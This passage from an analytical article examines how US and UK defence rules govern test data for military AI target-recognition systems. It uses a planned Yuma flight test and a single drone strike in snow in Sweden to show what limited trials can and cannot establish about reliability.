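| Relation to training data | No shared examples; both familiar and new kinds of input | Separate collection where possible |
| Link to intended use | Existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning | Requirements must state the distributions of training and test data |
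| Coverage | Test plans must describe coverage of expected conditions | Tests must span the whole operating domain, including realistic edge cases |

Both documents support most of the procedure above. The U.S. Department of Defense also wants the withheld test set to grow over time. It suggests judging a test by how much the test data differ from the training data, and by whether combinations of features found in the field also occur in the dataset. It names combinatorial testing as one method. It also asks for "model cards", which are short documents that give a model's results under various relevant conditions.

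However, neither document's rules on test data set a minimum number of trials per condition or require developers to report results for the worst condition. The American ban on shared examples is also weaker than it sounds, because two neighbouring video frames count as different examples. A developer could train on one and a tester could use the other without technically breaking the rule. Under the British rules, subsets of a single dataset should share its characteristics, which a random split achieves very well, but separate collection, the option those rules prefer, is the better safeguard.

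JSP 936 also recommends over-representing rare classes where a model needs more examples to learn them. This is good advice for training and for measuring recall, but testers who do the same in a test set must correct for it before they report precision.

The American manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because procedures for testing them are still immature. Its rules therefore don't cover planning software built on either. The British cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

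Both governments have since added guidance. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) produced a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, restates the aim of gathering evidence under operationally representative conditions. JSP 936 is to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

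### A flight test at Yuma

The US Army plans to fly its aided target recognition software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that the Army trains the models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it.

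Training on varied images should help, but it doesn't show how well the models perform in each environment. To measure that, the Army would need to withhold some environments from training and publish, or at least record, a score for each. The report doesn't say how many environments the images cover or whether the Army withheld any.

A flight test in the desert at Yuma in one season, with one sensor and at all three light levels, would cover 3 of the 240 strata in the earlier example. It could still reveal problems that no image set can, such as vibration, a slow processor or a poor link between the recognition software and the software that coordinates several drones. The Army should treat a good result as evidence that the whole system works in the desert, and look elsewhere for evidence about forests and snow.

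### One strike in the snow

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes the flight, which used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems on a drone from BAE Systems Bofors. People set the mission's limits and started it, and a pilot stood by but didn't intervene.

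The strike shows that such a drone can pick out a vehicle in snow and attack it, which is useful to know because Maven's models failed on snow in Ukraine. But one strike gives almost no information about how often the drone would succeed. After one success in one trial, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent, because a drone that fails 19 times out of 20 would still succeed in a single trial one time in 20. (The 3/*n* rule works only for larger samples.)

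Even that calculation assumes the companies would have reported a failure. If a drone succeeds 30 percent of the time and its makers fly it ten times, they have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one success to report. Nothing suggests this happened in Sweden, but the account doesn't give the number of attempts. BAE's own release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

The account also leaves out whether the training images came from the same range and whether the objects included decoys or civilian vehicles. The drone stayed connected throughout, so the flight didn't test what happens when jamming cuts the connection. A useful next step would be 30 flights over several snowy sites, with vehicles the developers had not filmed and some flights where the right decision is not to attack.

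### Is a narrower claim enough?

One objection to this approach is that no test set can cover every condition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The National Academies call it "a certainty" that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. If so, a test set with 240 carefully filled strata may only give false comfort, because a model used in war will encounter conditions outside all of them.

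Testers can limit their claim to specific conditions rather than trying to cover every one. For example, a few hundred good trials are enough to test the claim that "this detector finds at least 90 percent of uncamouflaged tanks in open desert, by day, with this camera, at up to 1,500 metres." A force that later needs the detector in forests can test it there separately.

This reply works well for terrain, season, light and sensors, because a force can see when they change. The UK Ministry of Defence builds its rules around this idea, requiring its teams to define the environment in which a system has performed acceptably, monitor whether the system is still in it, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. Without that monitoring, a narrow claim is little better than a broad one, since a unit that has only a desert-tested detector may well use it in snow.

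Limiting a claim to stated conditions helps less when the enemy controls those conditions. A test report can limit its results to uncamouflaged tanks, but an operator can't check whether a tank that the detector missed was camouflaged. Strata also hide variation that nobody thought to list, such as dust from a passing column. A narrow claim can therefore be wrong even within its stated conditions, and the force needs new labelled trials from the field to find out.

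Even so, a narrow claim is better than an average over whatever images happen to exist, because a commander can see which uses have evidence behind them and the next collection team can see which rows of the table are empty. A force that can run only 3,000 trials should use them on the ten or so strata it expects to fight in and mark the rest as untested.
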